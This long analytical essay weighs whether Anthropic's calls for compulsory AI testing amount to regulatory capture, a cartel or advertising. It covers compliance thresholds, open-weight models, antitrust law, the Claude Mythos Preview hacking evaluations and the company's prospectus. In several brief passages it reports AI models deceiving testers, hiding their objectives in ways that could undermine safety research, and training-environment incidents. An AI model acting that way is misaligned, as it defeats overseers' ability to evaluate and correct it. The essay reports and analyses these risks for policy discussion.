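Steven Sinofsky, who once ran Microsoft's Windows division, made an early version of the argument in *Regulating AI by Executive Order is the Real AI Risk* (2023). He thought President Biden's order on AI would give established companies control of the next computing platform. His claim is about the order's effects, so it could be true even if no company had asked for the order.

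David Sacks, a venture capitalist and formerly Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", according to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026). By August 2026 he was mostly worried about delay. He called the proposed regulator a "DMV for AI", after the offices where Americans queue for driving licences, and predicted that models would wait in line while China pulled ahead. Anthropic responds to the accusation of regulatory capture by pointing out that the laws it has supported exempt smaller developers.

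Erick Erickson, a conservative commentator, published a fuller version of this argument on Townhall in September. He argues that a large company can easily absorb the fixed cost of an audit but a start-up cannot, whereas liability for damage grows with what a product does and would cost Anthropic more. He names Meta, which releases open models, as the most exposed competitor. Erickson discloses that Anthropic's own model, Claude, wrote nearly all of the column after he asked it to tie the points together, but what Claude writes is not an admission by Anthropic.

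Amodei's essay of November 30 drew similar objections. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, objected that regulation designed for laboratories with large legal teams lets incumbents write the rules and shut out newcomers. He also complained that Amodei had a plan for aligning AI but not the officials who would control it. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) reproduces a parody that retitles his first essay "We Must Regulate My Competition". The article's own theory is that Amodei's associates would staff the regulating institutions, a charge that depends on evaluators' ties to Anthropic's investors.

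The Patriot Post's *Amodei Says, ‘Regulate Me, Please!’* (2026) asks who benefits, but it is mostly about competence. Amodei concedes that clever models can deceive their testers and that developers understand little of what happens inside their models, and the article questions whether officials understand any more. If all this is right, testing might not work well, whether or not Amodei is sincere.

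Anthropic was also in a poor position to capture the present government. Quartz reports that the administration had put the company on a national security blacklist after it refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Few companies that wanted only a friendly regulator would choose that moment to give officials more power over them. However, a testing law would probably outlast this administration.

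### Who would have to comply

Anthropic (2026) proposed in June that the duties apply only to developers of models that take more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP) to train. To be covered, a developer would also have to either earn more than $500 million a year from AI, adjusted for inflation, or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

10²⁵ is a 1 followed by 25 zeros. To estimate how many operations it takes to train a typical language model, engineers multiply the number of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) by the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data, then multiply the result by 6. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training data needs about 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just under the threshold.

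Training a model with 10²⁵ operations is not expensive by the industry's standards. If a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second and costs $2 an hour to rent, the training takes about 7 million chip-hours, or $14 million. If testing and reporting cost another $20 million, the rule would more than double the cost of the smallest model it covers.

Sacks is therefore right that the computing threshold alone would catch companies well behind the leaders. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that he puts the leading models at about 10²⁷ FLOP, a hundred times the threshold. The gap will matter more as cheaper computing lets small companies afford larger training runs.

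The financial condition changes the result. The table below assumes that every developer has trained a model above the computing threshold and spends $20 million a year on compliance. That figure is illustrative, since nobody has yet had to comply with such a law.

| Developer | Must it comply? | What $20 million amounts to |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, at its sales rate in the third quarter of 2026 (about $68 billion a year) | Yes | 0.03% of revenue |
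| Company earning just over $500 million a year from AI | Yes | 4% of revenue |
| New company with no revenue, spending just over $1 billion a year on AI research | Yes | 2% of research spending |
| Start-up earning $100 million and spending $300 million on research | No | Nothing |

The first figure comes from Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months*, which gives revenue of roughly $17 billion for the quarter. Relative to revenue, the burden on the company just over the threshold is about 136 times as heavy as Anthropic's. Steps 1 and 2 of the argument hold for these mid-sized companies but not for the start-up, the kind of company critics mention most.

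Anthropic's history shows how high the financial thresholds are. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses*, it had $41 million in revenue in 2023 and an operating loss of $551 million. That puts its total operating costs at about $590 million, so it would have been exempt that year regardless of what models it trained. In 2024 its revenue was $386 million, still below the threshold, but its operating costs had reached about $3.4 billion, and the rule would very likely have covered it because of its research spending. A new company that grew the same way would be exempt until it had billions to spend.

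This is fairly strong evidence that Anthropic did not design the threshold to keep start-ups out. A company with that aim could have proposed a threshold based on computing alone and defended it as simple and objective. The evidence is much weaker for well-funded entrants, the new companies most likely to threaten Anthropic, because they would have to comply. However, compliance costs equal to 2% of research spending would rarely deter investors who had already put up $1 billion.

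That conclusion depends on compliance costing about $20 million a year. If it cost $200 million, the company just over the revenue line would pay 40% of its revenue, and the new company would pay 20% of its research budget. Critics who want to defend the capture argument would do best to show that the cost is closer to $200 million, perhaps because the security requirements are expensive.

They could also point to delay. If a new model would raise Anthropic's revenue by 10%, each month of waiting costs it about $570 million, far more than the tests would. The new company spends at least $83 million on research in the same month and has no other product to sell. Anthropic loses more, but the new company is more likely to run out of money. Waiting in Sacks's queue therefore threatens entrants more than the audit fees do.

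The June framework would not necessarily create a queue. It requires regular outside evaluation, and a violation would trigger the agency's proposed power to stop new releases. A bottleneck could still form if there are too few qualified evaluators and the largest developers hire them first. Anthropic admits that there is no mature supply of evaluators and suggests public or pooled funding to create one. The Foundation for American Innovation, writing about a rival House bill called the FRONTIER Act, expects a market for private verifiers to attract former AI engineers and people from the insurance industry.

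### Companies near the line

A threshold can affect companies that don't have to comply. Suppose a developer has $490 million in annual revenue, just under the revenue threshold, and keeps 20% of any additional revenue as profit. If crossing the threshold would cost it $20 million, it would need $100 million in extra sales to cover that cost. It might postpone growth, or train a smaller model to stay below the computing threshold.

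Companies do limit their growth to avoid regulation. In *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (2016), Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen found that an unusual number of French firms had just under 50 employees, the size at which many labour regulations begin. If AI developers began to cluster just below $500 million in revenue, that would be good evidence that the threshold was holding back growth.

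Customers may also ask for more than the law requires. *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a note by the law firm Baker Botts on Anthropic's later draft bill, advises businesses to discuss safety testing with their AI suppliers, because the practices in the bill will probably influence future contracts. A start-up could be exempt from the law and still lose a sale because it has no independent evaluation to show.

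The best-known evidence that regulation hurts small technology firms comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that took effect in 2018. Rebecca Janssen and colleagues' *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's store from 2016 to 2019. It concludes that the law caused about a third of the available apps to leave the store, and finds that launches of new apps fell by half.

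Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg's *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023) examined the outside technology suppliers that websites use. After the EU's General Data Protection Regulation took effect, websites cut their use of these suppliers by 15% and were more likely to drop small ones, so the market became 17% more concentrated. Google and Facebook gained relative to the others. The overall effect had faded by the end of 2018, but it persisted among advertising suppliers, which regulators watched most closely.

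These studies support the first two steps of the capture argument. They are a poor guide to what Anthropic's proposal would do, because the GDPR has no revenue threshold that exempts most small firms from its main duties. They are better evidence of what could happen if Congress kept the proposal's testing duties but dropped its financial condition.

Sacks thinks the danger is real. In October he wrote that some ideas in Anthropic's draft bill could be reasonable if Congress limited them to true frontier companies, but that the text would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). Baker Botts attributes the financial condition to the June framework, and if the bill omits or weakens that condition, Sacks's objection is much stronger against the bill than against the framework.

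Even a well-chosen threshold won't stay right for long. LawAI, a legal research institute, compares thresholds to speed limits. Nothing special happens between 65 and 66 miles an hour, but the law has to draw a line somewhere and should update it as technology changes. Anthropic proposes that an agency review the criteria at least once a year, with advice from industry among others. Anthropic's position in those reviews will be good evidence of its motive. The capture argument will be much weaker if Anthropic supports raising the computing threshold as the most advanced models use more computing power, and much stronger than it is now if Anthropic resists while the threshold covers more and more small companies.

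### Meta and open-weight models

Fixed costs don't support Erickson's claim that Meta has the most to lose, because Meta can afford as many auditors as Anthropic can. He puts Meta's profit last year at over $60 billion, and $20 million is about 0.03% of that.

Testing rules might hurt Meta because of the way it releases models. A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and the developer of an open-weight model publishes them so that anyone can download, run and modify it. Customers can avoid paying the developer for each use and keep their data on their own machines. Erickson says that open models trail the best closed ones by about four months, close enough to limit what closed developers can charge.

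A developer that releases a model's weights can stop distributing them, but it cannot recall the copies people have already downloaded, and users can train away the model's refusals. By contrast, if Anthropic learns that criminals are misusing a model on its servers, it can block their accounts or withdraw the model.

Under Anthropic's framework, an agency could act when a model poses a significant risk of catastrophe even with its safeguards. An open-weight model might fail this test when an equally capable closed model passes, because only the closed model's developer monitors its users. The agency could also order developers to restrict access to models already in use, which the developer of an open-weight model could not do.

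The same rule can therefore be worded neutrally and still be much harder on open models. People who fear catastrophe and people who fear competition from Meta would both support it, so we can't tell from its effect on open models which fear motivates Amodei.

A low-risk open model is a better test of a company's motives. Suppose evaluators remove the model's safeguards, try to make it help with weapons or cyberattacks, and find that it adds little to what people can already do. A company worried about catastrophe should not object to the model's release. If the company still demanded that the developer track every copy, it would more likely be protecting its market.

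In *An open letter to Dario*, the software engineer Jake Gold (2026) proposes a different test. He believes that Amodei is sincere and asks him to support a law requiring companies to publish the weights of every model they offer to the public. Gold thinks this would slow the industry down, and it would certainly cost Anthropic a great deal of money. But someone who believes that advanced models could help make biological weapons has an obvious reason not to want them on everyone's computer. Amodei would refuse whether he cared only about safety or only about money, so his refusal would not show which motive he had.

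### Permission for competitors to slow down together

A company could also want regulation because it lets competitors make agreements that would otherwise be illegal. In September Amodei wrote that antitrust law made it useful for the US government to mediate, or at least enable, discussions among companies about pace. Sacks replied, in a post that Erickson quotes, "Stop pretending antitrust law has to be suspended so you can form a cartel."

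A cartel is a group of competitors that agree to limit competition, typically by raising prices or restricting output. An agreement to delay new models has some of the same effects. Each company can spend less on competing, sell its current models for longer and worry less about falling behind. The current leader gains most from keeping the companies' ranking as it is. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public when Amodei called for the race to slow down.

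The Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and safety is not an automatic excuse. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected engineers' argument that their ban on competitive bidding was justified because low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. A company that sincerely wanted a joint slowdown would therefore have good reason to involve the government first, but so would a company that wanted a cartel. Either could legally lobby Congress to authorize the slowdown.

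Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Sacks instead wants the companies to slow down and stop asking for anything in return. The companies answer that a developer that slows down alone loses ground to the rest. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets Anthropic's filing for investors to mean that it will accept embedded evaluators even if no other company does, but will pace development only if the whole industry does. By his count, Anthropic has $131 billion on hand, enough to survive a slowdown that might ruin a poorer rival.

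The same filing contains evidence against the cartel theory. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, says that Anthropic describes recursive self-improvement as the core of its business plan and expects to lose to rivals without it. A legal speed limit would restrict that work. Rivals would face the limit too, so Anthropic might keep its position, but it would give up a large opportunity.

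Whether a speed limit would protect the leading companies also depends on which models it covers. Anthropic already waits 14 days before using any new model that advances the frontier to work on future models, except for safety research. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. If the law also covered only models that advance the frontier, it would hold back the leader while others caught up, so a cartel of leading companies would be unlikely to want it. A limit on every company's pace would be more suspicious.

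Outsiders will need to see the terms of any agreement to judge it. Clauses on prices, customers or hiring would support Sacks's charge, as would secret meetings or a permanent exemption from antitrust law. The charge would be weaker if an agency set the limits, if they were public and expired unless the agency renewed them, and if they tightened only when tests showed more danger.

Companies' views on who should be in charge of testing are also evidence of their motives. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has proposed a body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves under government supervision. Altman and Musk praised the idea, according to *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026). Ramzanali and Lenhart would prefer a new expert agency that enforces testing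 and also promotes competition. A company that wanted slower development but not a cartel should find it fairly easy to accept an agency with a duty to promote competition.

### A mild rule to avoid a harsher one

A company that expects regulation anyway may want to propose its own version first. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) mentions proposals for heavy taxes on AI companies, a pause in frontier development and a cabinet-level department. Compulsory testing is mild by comparison, and Mother Jones complains that Anthropic's draft bill would let the government block a model only in extreme cases.

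Strict liability, under which a company pays for harm its product causes even if it was careful, could be expensive too. Sacks prefers product liability to an approval system, and *Guardrails, Not Roadblocks*, an article on the website Truth on the Market, argues that courts are less prone to capture than agencies. Amodei would keep existing liability alongside testing, but Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes him as tying liability to a failure to take reasonable care, a milder standard than strict liability.

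A testing law could also protect companies from the government's existing powers. On June 12 Anthropic cut off access to two models because of US export controls, and restored it on July 1, after the government lifted the restrictions. Constantin (2026) reports in *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* that AI executives who had backed Trump's deregulation now considered his improvised interventions worse than anything Biden had proposed. Anthropic's draft bill would limit such interventions, because only the Commerce Department could seek to halt a model, and it would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington (The News International, *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*).

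The dates limit how much the threat of harsher rules can explain Anthropic's support for testing. Anthropic published its framework on June 10, two days before the shutdown, so the shutdown did not prompt the framework, though it may well have influenced the draft bill. The company could have seen harsher rules coming, but it had already given compulsory testing its conditional support in March 2025, when few people in Washington were discussing a ban.

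Someone can also prefer a mild rule because they think a harsh one would do more harm than good. Amodei says stopping AI development would give up great benefits and might let authoritarian states build the most powerful systems first. If he believes this, he would oppose a ban, even one that cost Anthropic nothing.

His sincerity will be easier to judge if the threat of a ban recedes, because a company that wanted testing only to avoid a ban would then stop spending money and calling in political favours to get it. Anthropic's response would also be informative if Congress strengthened the testing bill enough to hurt the company. Anthropic could object to particular clauses and still be sincere, but if it raised a new objection each time lawmakers answered the last one, it would look as if it had never wanted the law.

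### Sharing responsibility with the government

If a model causes a disaster after passing an official test, its developer can say that the government approved the model. This might help in court and would almost certainly help in front of a congressional committee. A company could want testing for this reason even if it thought the tests were useless.

Anthropic's framework gives up the most valuable legal protection that testing rules could offer developers, since complying with the federal rules would not by itself shield them from claims under state law. Developers could still benefit politically, because voters may blame an agency that missed a danger as much as the company that created it. Investors may also feel safer buying shares in a company whose products have official approval.

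Testing can also increase the blame a company faces. Under the framework, an outside evaluator would publish a review stating whether it disagreed with the developer's risk assessment. If the evaluator warned of a danger and the developer released the model anyway, a victim's lawyer could use the review as strong evidence against the developer. A company that wanted testing only as protection from blame would prefer a simple pass mark, a confidential report and an evaluator who was reluctant to object.

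The charge would gain support if Anthropic or OpenAI later asked for immunity in return for passing the tests, or blamed the agency for every accident. A company would weaken the charge if it accepted responsibility for harm from a model that had passed, especially when it could easily have blamed the evaluator's mistake.

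## The argument that warnings of danger are advertising

Calling a product dangerous can be a way of saying that it works. A model that can break into a bank's network must be very good with computers, and the bank might want to buy it for that reason. Critics who call the companies' warnings advertising say the same about their requests for testing, since a company that asks to be tested seems to expect to pass. Unlike an attempt to hold off competitors with regulation, advertising can work even if Congress never passes a law.

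The accusation can mean that the companies exaggerate the danger, or that they talk about it to sell their models. A carmaker that advertises a top speed of 200 miles an hour is trying to sell cars even if the figure is correct. Outside testers can check the speed but not the company's reason for mentioning it.

### Which warnings would make good advertisements

Only some dangers make a product look good. A model that can write cyberweapons looks powerful, but a chatbot that invents court cases just looks bad at its job. If the warnings are advertising, we would expect companies to talk a lot about cyberweapons and as little as possible about invented court cases or their own mistakes.

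Anthropic's statements fit this prediction only partly. In June Amodei wrote that Claude Mythos Preview "proves beyond doubt" that AI models now matter to national strategy, a claim that would work well as advertising. But a customer who read his September essay could reasonably conclude that Anthropic is careless. According to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026), he admitted that Anthropic had had incidents similar to OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face, though less serious, and that they happened partly because the company had failed to filter out broken training environments. He also said that people still understand only a tiny fraction of what happens inside the models.

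Lee Vinsel, who studies the history of technology, coined the term "criti-hype" in his 2021 essay *You're Doing It Wrong* for criticism that feeds on hype and spreads it further. For example, a critic who warns that social media companies can control people's minds has accepted what those companies tell advertisers and only added that it is bad. Vinsel was writing mainly about academics and journalists. People now apply the idea to AI companies, which on this view supply both the hype and the criticism. The natural response to Vinsel's complaint is to check whether the technology works as its sellers claim, which he said critics had failed to do.

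A related charge is safetywashing, which means presenting ordinary commercial or capability work as a contribution to safety. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Richard Ren and colleagues combined language models' scores on standard tests of ability into a single capability score, then checked how closely the models' results on safety benchmarks followed it. Results on many of the benchmarks, including a popular test of truthfulness, followed it closely. A developer could therefore train a larger model and announce its higher "safety" score as progress on safety without having done any safety work. But more capable models did worse on a test of knowledge useful for making weapons, because knowing more counts as less safe on that test.

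The models in that study are now old, but the problem it identified also affects testing laws. If an official test mostly rewarded general ability, the leading developers would pass easily, and asking for testing would amount to asking for a certificate that required no extra work.

A company can also ask for a test because it expects to do better than its rivals. Suppose three models would score 90, 60 and 30 on a test of their safeguards, and customers know these scores but not which model would get which. If nobody takes the test, customers expect 60 from each, so the developer of the best model gains by publishing its 90. Customers then expect 45 from each of the other two, so the middle developer publishes its 60, and everyone can work out the last score. Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) analyses this kind of reasoning in general.

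If customers behaved like this, the best developer could advertise its safety without a law, just by hiring an evaluator that customers trusted and publishing the result. A developer that asks for compulsory testing must want something more, such as to make its rivals more cautious or to get an official seal that carries more weight than a private one.

A bad result on a test of dangerous abilities can be good advertising. Doing badly in a crash test makes a car look bad, but being alarmingly good at hacking makes a model look excellent. If the government can only publish the result, the developer may gain from a bad one. If the government can also block the release, a high hacking score combined with weak safeguards could keep the model off the market. A company's request for testing is therefore better evidence of sincerity when it includes giving the government the power to block a release.

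### Who might be persuaded

Amodei openly says that safety attracts people. He calls his strategy a "Race to the Top", in which a company adopts a responsible practice, benefits from it, and so pushes competitors to copy it. In his November essay, he writes that Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates, many of whom joined because of such a practice. He asks those candidates to tell the companies they turned down which practice it was. After a few have done so, he says, those companies become much more interested in it. He says he sometimes sees a similar effect with customers and the media.

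In Amodei's account, Anthropic's strategy depends on benefiting from its reputation for safety, because competitors would have little reason to copy a practice that brought only losses. Critics who point out this benefit therefore aren't exposing anything the company has hidden. But his account also makes it harder to treat each safety practice as a sacrifice, because Anthropic gains something valuable if a practice helps it hire a researcher whom OpenAI also wanted.

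The strategy rewards practices that outsiders can see. A job candidate can easily find out that a company has withheld a model, but not whether it ignored an internal warning. A race to the top could therefore lead companies to adopt well-publicised safety measures while neglecting less visible work, even if everyone involved meant well.

The State of AI, a commentary site, reports that Coxon joined Anthropic because of its reputation for safety. It argues that for five years, talk of existential risk did Anthropic unusually little harm and helped it stand out from other laboratories.

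It is less clear that investors like the warnings. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' interests against a public purpose. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested this could lead some investors to value the stock less. Fortune (2026) quoted the cloud-computing analyst David Linthicum, who said anyone betting on these companies should have expected the government to intervene once the companies built something powerful enough to scare people.

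Another theory is that investors might welcome a slower and cheaper race. After Amodei's September essay, the Semafor journalist Reed Albergotti suggested in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models* (2026) that spending billions on a race to build the biggest models may not be the best sales pitch. But Anthropic has already committed much of the money. Yeni Safak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* puts its commitments for chips and servers since late 2025 at no less than $417 billion, which it owes regardless of business conditions. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old. A long slowdown would leave it paying for those chips while its products aged, although it would suffer less if its rivals slowed down too.

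Officials are the hardest audience to assess. A company that warns about a danger can become the one that officials call when they worry about it. However, Anthropic's safety positions have also cost it government business. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) recounts how Trump told federal agencies in February to stop using the company's models because of its dispute with the military over surveillance and autonomous weapons. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but in September an appeals panel upheld its designation as a security risk. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a commentary from June, rejects the charge of hypocrisy because Anthropic had paid "a real and continuing price" for one of its safety positions that spring, presumably this one. The episode shows that Anthropic is willing to lose business over some principles, but it doesn't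 show that the company was candid about how dangerous its models are.

### Claude Mythos Preview

The most important test of the advertising theory began on April 7, 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not release the model to the public. The company credited the model with finding thousands of vulnerabilities, including a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. It also reported an experiment in which models tried to turn known flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks. Claude Opus 4.6, its previous model, succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times.

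Outsiders could not check most of this at the time. Anthropic said that more than 99% of the vulnerabilities were still unpatched, so publishing them would have helped attackers. For some of them, it instead published cryptographic hashes, which are short fingerprints of documents that don't reveal their contents. When Anthropic later publishes a full report, anyone can compute its hash, compare it with the published one, and confirm that the company had already written the report in April.

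Anthropic started Project Glasswing instead of selling the model generally. The project gave access to about a dozen large partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software, so they could find and fix flaws before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

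Critics called this marketing almost at once. The security expert Bruce Schneier described the announcement as a PR play that had worked, although he took the underlying trend in AI hacking seriously. Altman compared Anthropic to someone who announces he has built a bomb and then offers to sell you a shelter. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a software engineer's blog post, criticizes AI companies for repeating the same message since 2019.

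In February 2019 OpenAI said that its language model GPT-2 was too dangerous to release in full, and it published the model in stages over the rest of the year. *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* points out that the two episodes involve some of the same people. Amodei led the research team that built GPT-2, and Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, made the public case for holding it back. Clark later co-founded Anthropic with Amodei and others. When OpenAI released the full model in November 2019, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. That is a good reason to distrust a similar warning from the same people, although a false alarm doesn't show that they were pretending.

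A better check came in 2026, when UK AISI, the British government's testing body, examined Mythos Preview and published its results within a week of the announcement. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025.

UK AISI also tested models on a simulated company network called The Last Ones. An attacker has to complete 32 steps, from scouting the network to taking it over, and the institute estimates that a human would need about 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. No earlier model had completed it, and the next best, Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps.

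Ten attempts is a small sample. If a model succeeds in 3 of 10, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The simulation was also easier than many real attacks, because nobody was defending the network and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. UK AISI said it could not tell whether Mythos Preview could break into well-defended systems.

The institute measured how well the model attacks networks, not how many new flaws it finds in real software. The best outside evidence on new flaws comes from the people who maintain that software, and their experiences differed. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, fixed 271 vulnerabilities found by Mythos Preview in a single release, compared with 22 found by Opus 4.6 for an earlier one. The model's report on curl, a widely used data-transfer tool, led to only one confirmed vulnerability, of low severity, and curl's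 lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, concluded that the hype was primarily marketing. Developers and researchers had already checked curl intensively, including with other AI tools, so it may have had few flaws left to find.

The security company AISLE raised a different doubt. It gave small, cheap models the code containing some of the flaws that Anthropic had publicised, and several models spotted them, which suggests that Mythos Preview was less unusual than Anthropic's examples implied. But AISLE had pointed the models to the right pieces of code, and finding those in a large program is much of the work. AISLE also sells AI security tools, so it had a commercial interest in the result.

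Together, the tests are strong evidence that Anthropic didn't make up the model's abilities, and on UK AISI's exercises the model was clearly ahead of its predecessors. It is harder to tell whether the model was too dangerous to release. A few weeks later, UK AISI found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 performed about as well, completing the network attack in 2 of 10 attempts. With so few attempts, the difference between 2 and 3 isn't meaningful. OpenAI had released GPT-5.5 to the public with safeguards. Perhaps Anthropic could have done the same in April, or perhaps OpenAI accepted a risk that Anthropic wouldn't.

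The tests reveal very little about Anthropic's motive. A company that feared a wave of attacks would want to give defenders a head start, but one that wanted publicity and large customers might also announce an astonishing product and let a few famous companies try it. Project Glasswing served both purposes, because the credits helped defenders search their code and introduced some of the world's largest technology buyers to an expensive model. Anthropic may also have lacked the computing capacity to serve everyone, in which case it gave up less by withholding the model than it seems.

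Some details count in Anthropic's favour. Its $4 million in grants to open-source groups went to people who will probably never be major customers, though the sum is small for such a company. The delay in releasing the model is stronger evidence. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held the model back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". The public first heard of the model in late March, when Fortune reported on a draft announcement that Anthropic had left in an unsecured data store, so the company got no publicity for the first weeks of the delay. However, some of that time would have gone on ordinary preparation for a release, and the estimate of the lost lead is Amodei's own.

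### Selling shares in a dangerous technology

Anthropic was preparing to go public during much of this period. On June 1, nine days before it published its proposal for compulsory testing, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had confidentially filed a draft prospectus. Amodei published his September essay while the company was seeking a $2 trillion valuation, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Infobae. Alberto, who writes the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, listed "a marketing ploy ahead of the IPO" among the readings of that essay. He took Amodei's worries at face value anyway in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, because he thought he could find weaknesses in the plan without questioning the motive.

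The timing is weak evidence that the warnings were advertising, because Anthropic issued prominent warnings in April, June, September and November, and almost any listing date would have fallen close to one. The company's value also didn't clearly rise with the volume of the warnings. Yeni Safak reports that its valuation fell from $2 trillion in mid-August to roughly $1.5 trillion by the time it published its prospectus on October 26. A drop in quarterly revenue growth from 145% to 45% could explain the fall. These figures can't show whether the warnings raised the valuation a little or lowered it.

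In the prospectus itself, Anthropic tells investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and Nolan notes that the company acknowledges this concern even within its own organisation. It says that models increasingly write its code and do its research, including safety research, so a model with the wrong aims could undermine that work. Models have also become better at hiding their objectives, and the company's ability to measure how well it has aligned them "may decline as a result". The insurance industry as a whole might not have enough money to cover a catastrophe.

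Anthropic also describes safety as a commercial burden, warning that its precautions could slow its progress relative to competitors that don't take them. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* reports, citing Reuters, that the company delayed training a new model for more than a month to protect it better against theft. Anthropic told investors that such delays could postpone revenue and leave it behind its rivals.

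An accident at another AI company could hurt Anthropic too. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* quotes Anthropic's warning that a serious incident involving any frontier model could cause "public backlash, and sweeping regulatory responses". Anthropic therefore has a commercial reason to want its rivals tested, even if testing doesn't weaken them. Airlines have a similar interest in each other's safety, because one airline's crash can frighten passengers away from flying. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* adds that Anthropic expects damage to its brand and finances if it fails to manage its own safety risks.

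The State of AI gives these admissions extra weight because Anthropic made them in a legal document, where risk factors carry liability and go to people deciding whether to buy shares. But that liability mostly discourages companies from leaving risks out, because investors who lose money may sue over a danger the company failed to mention. Hardly anyone sues because a listed danger never materialised. Jay Ritter, an expert on stock listings, notes in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that companies going public commonly disclose a wide range of risks.

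Anthropic did go further than usual. Its risk factors take up 93 of 335 pages, or 28%, while SpaceX's take up 38 of more than 250, or at most about 15%. Even so, a cautious lawyer who had never worried about AI could have advised Anthropic to include most of those pages.

The tone may be better evidence than the length. A prospectus is the main document a company uses to sell its shares, so if fear sold shares, Anthropic should have emphasized the danger there. Mowshowitz thinks it did the opposite, mentioning existential risk only briefly, treating the problem of controlling AI as fairly ordinary, and playing down how much it would pay for safety, to sound like a normal company. This is evidence against the theory that Anthropic exaggerates the danger to impress investors. It also suggests that the company changes its emphasis to suit its audience, which is a reason to read its other statements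 carefully.

The founders' letter in the prospectus comes close to the pattern critics describe. The founders write that "anything so powerful can be used for ill as well as good", which presents the danger as a consequence of the power. Both a sincere believer and someone who wanted to sell a powerful product would say this.

Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, after what Ortutay (2026) describes in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* as the largest initial public offering on record. On November 30, Amodei published his second essay on slowing down and announced the training delay. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the shares rose roughly 7% when the market opened. Critics could take this as proof that investors reward talk of danger.

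That conclusion would be too strong. Investors should already have known about the delay, because Anthropic had apparently disclosed it in its prospectus a month earlier. Tech Trenches points out that the index company MSCI was adding the stock to its global indexes at the close of trading that day, so funds that track those indexes had to buy it. Nolan also reports rumours over the preceding weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption. The company had not confirmed them and some experts thought they were overblown, but they could have excited traders.

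The rise does make it harder to call the announcement a sacrifice by shareholders. Tech Trenches has a stronger complaint, which is that Anthropic described the delay to investors as a business risk before the listing and to the public as an act of leadership afterwards. Both descriptions can be true, but people who read only the essay would not have learned that Anthropic had already made the decision by October.

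### What the founders wrote before they had a product

As Krueger pointed out, people feared AI before Anthropic and OpenAI existed, but the founders' early writings are better evidence of what the founders believed. In February 2015, ten months before he helped to found OpenAI, Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He was then running Y Combinator, which invests in start-ups, and had no AI model to sell.

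In a second post a few days later, he called for governments to regulate the development of such systems and suggested, among other things, that third parties should review parts of the software. He thanked several people for reading drafts, Amodei in particular. Both men were therefore discussing outside checks on AI years before either had a product to promote or competitors that such checks could burden.

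Amodei points to his research in 2016, when he and five colleagues published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. They imagined a cleaning robot that might knock over a vase because nobody had told it not to, or cover a mess so that it could no longer see anything to clean. The paper discusses five such problems, and they wrote that researchers need not invoke extreme scenarios to study them. It shows that Amodei worked on AI safety early, and several of the problems remain important. But it is poor evidence that he expected a catastrophe in 2016, since he and his co-authors deliberately wrote about more ordinary accidents.

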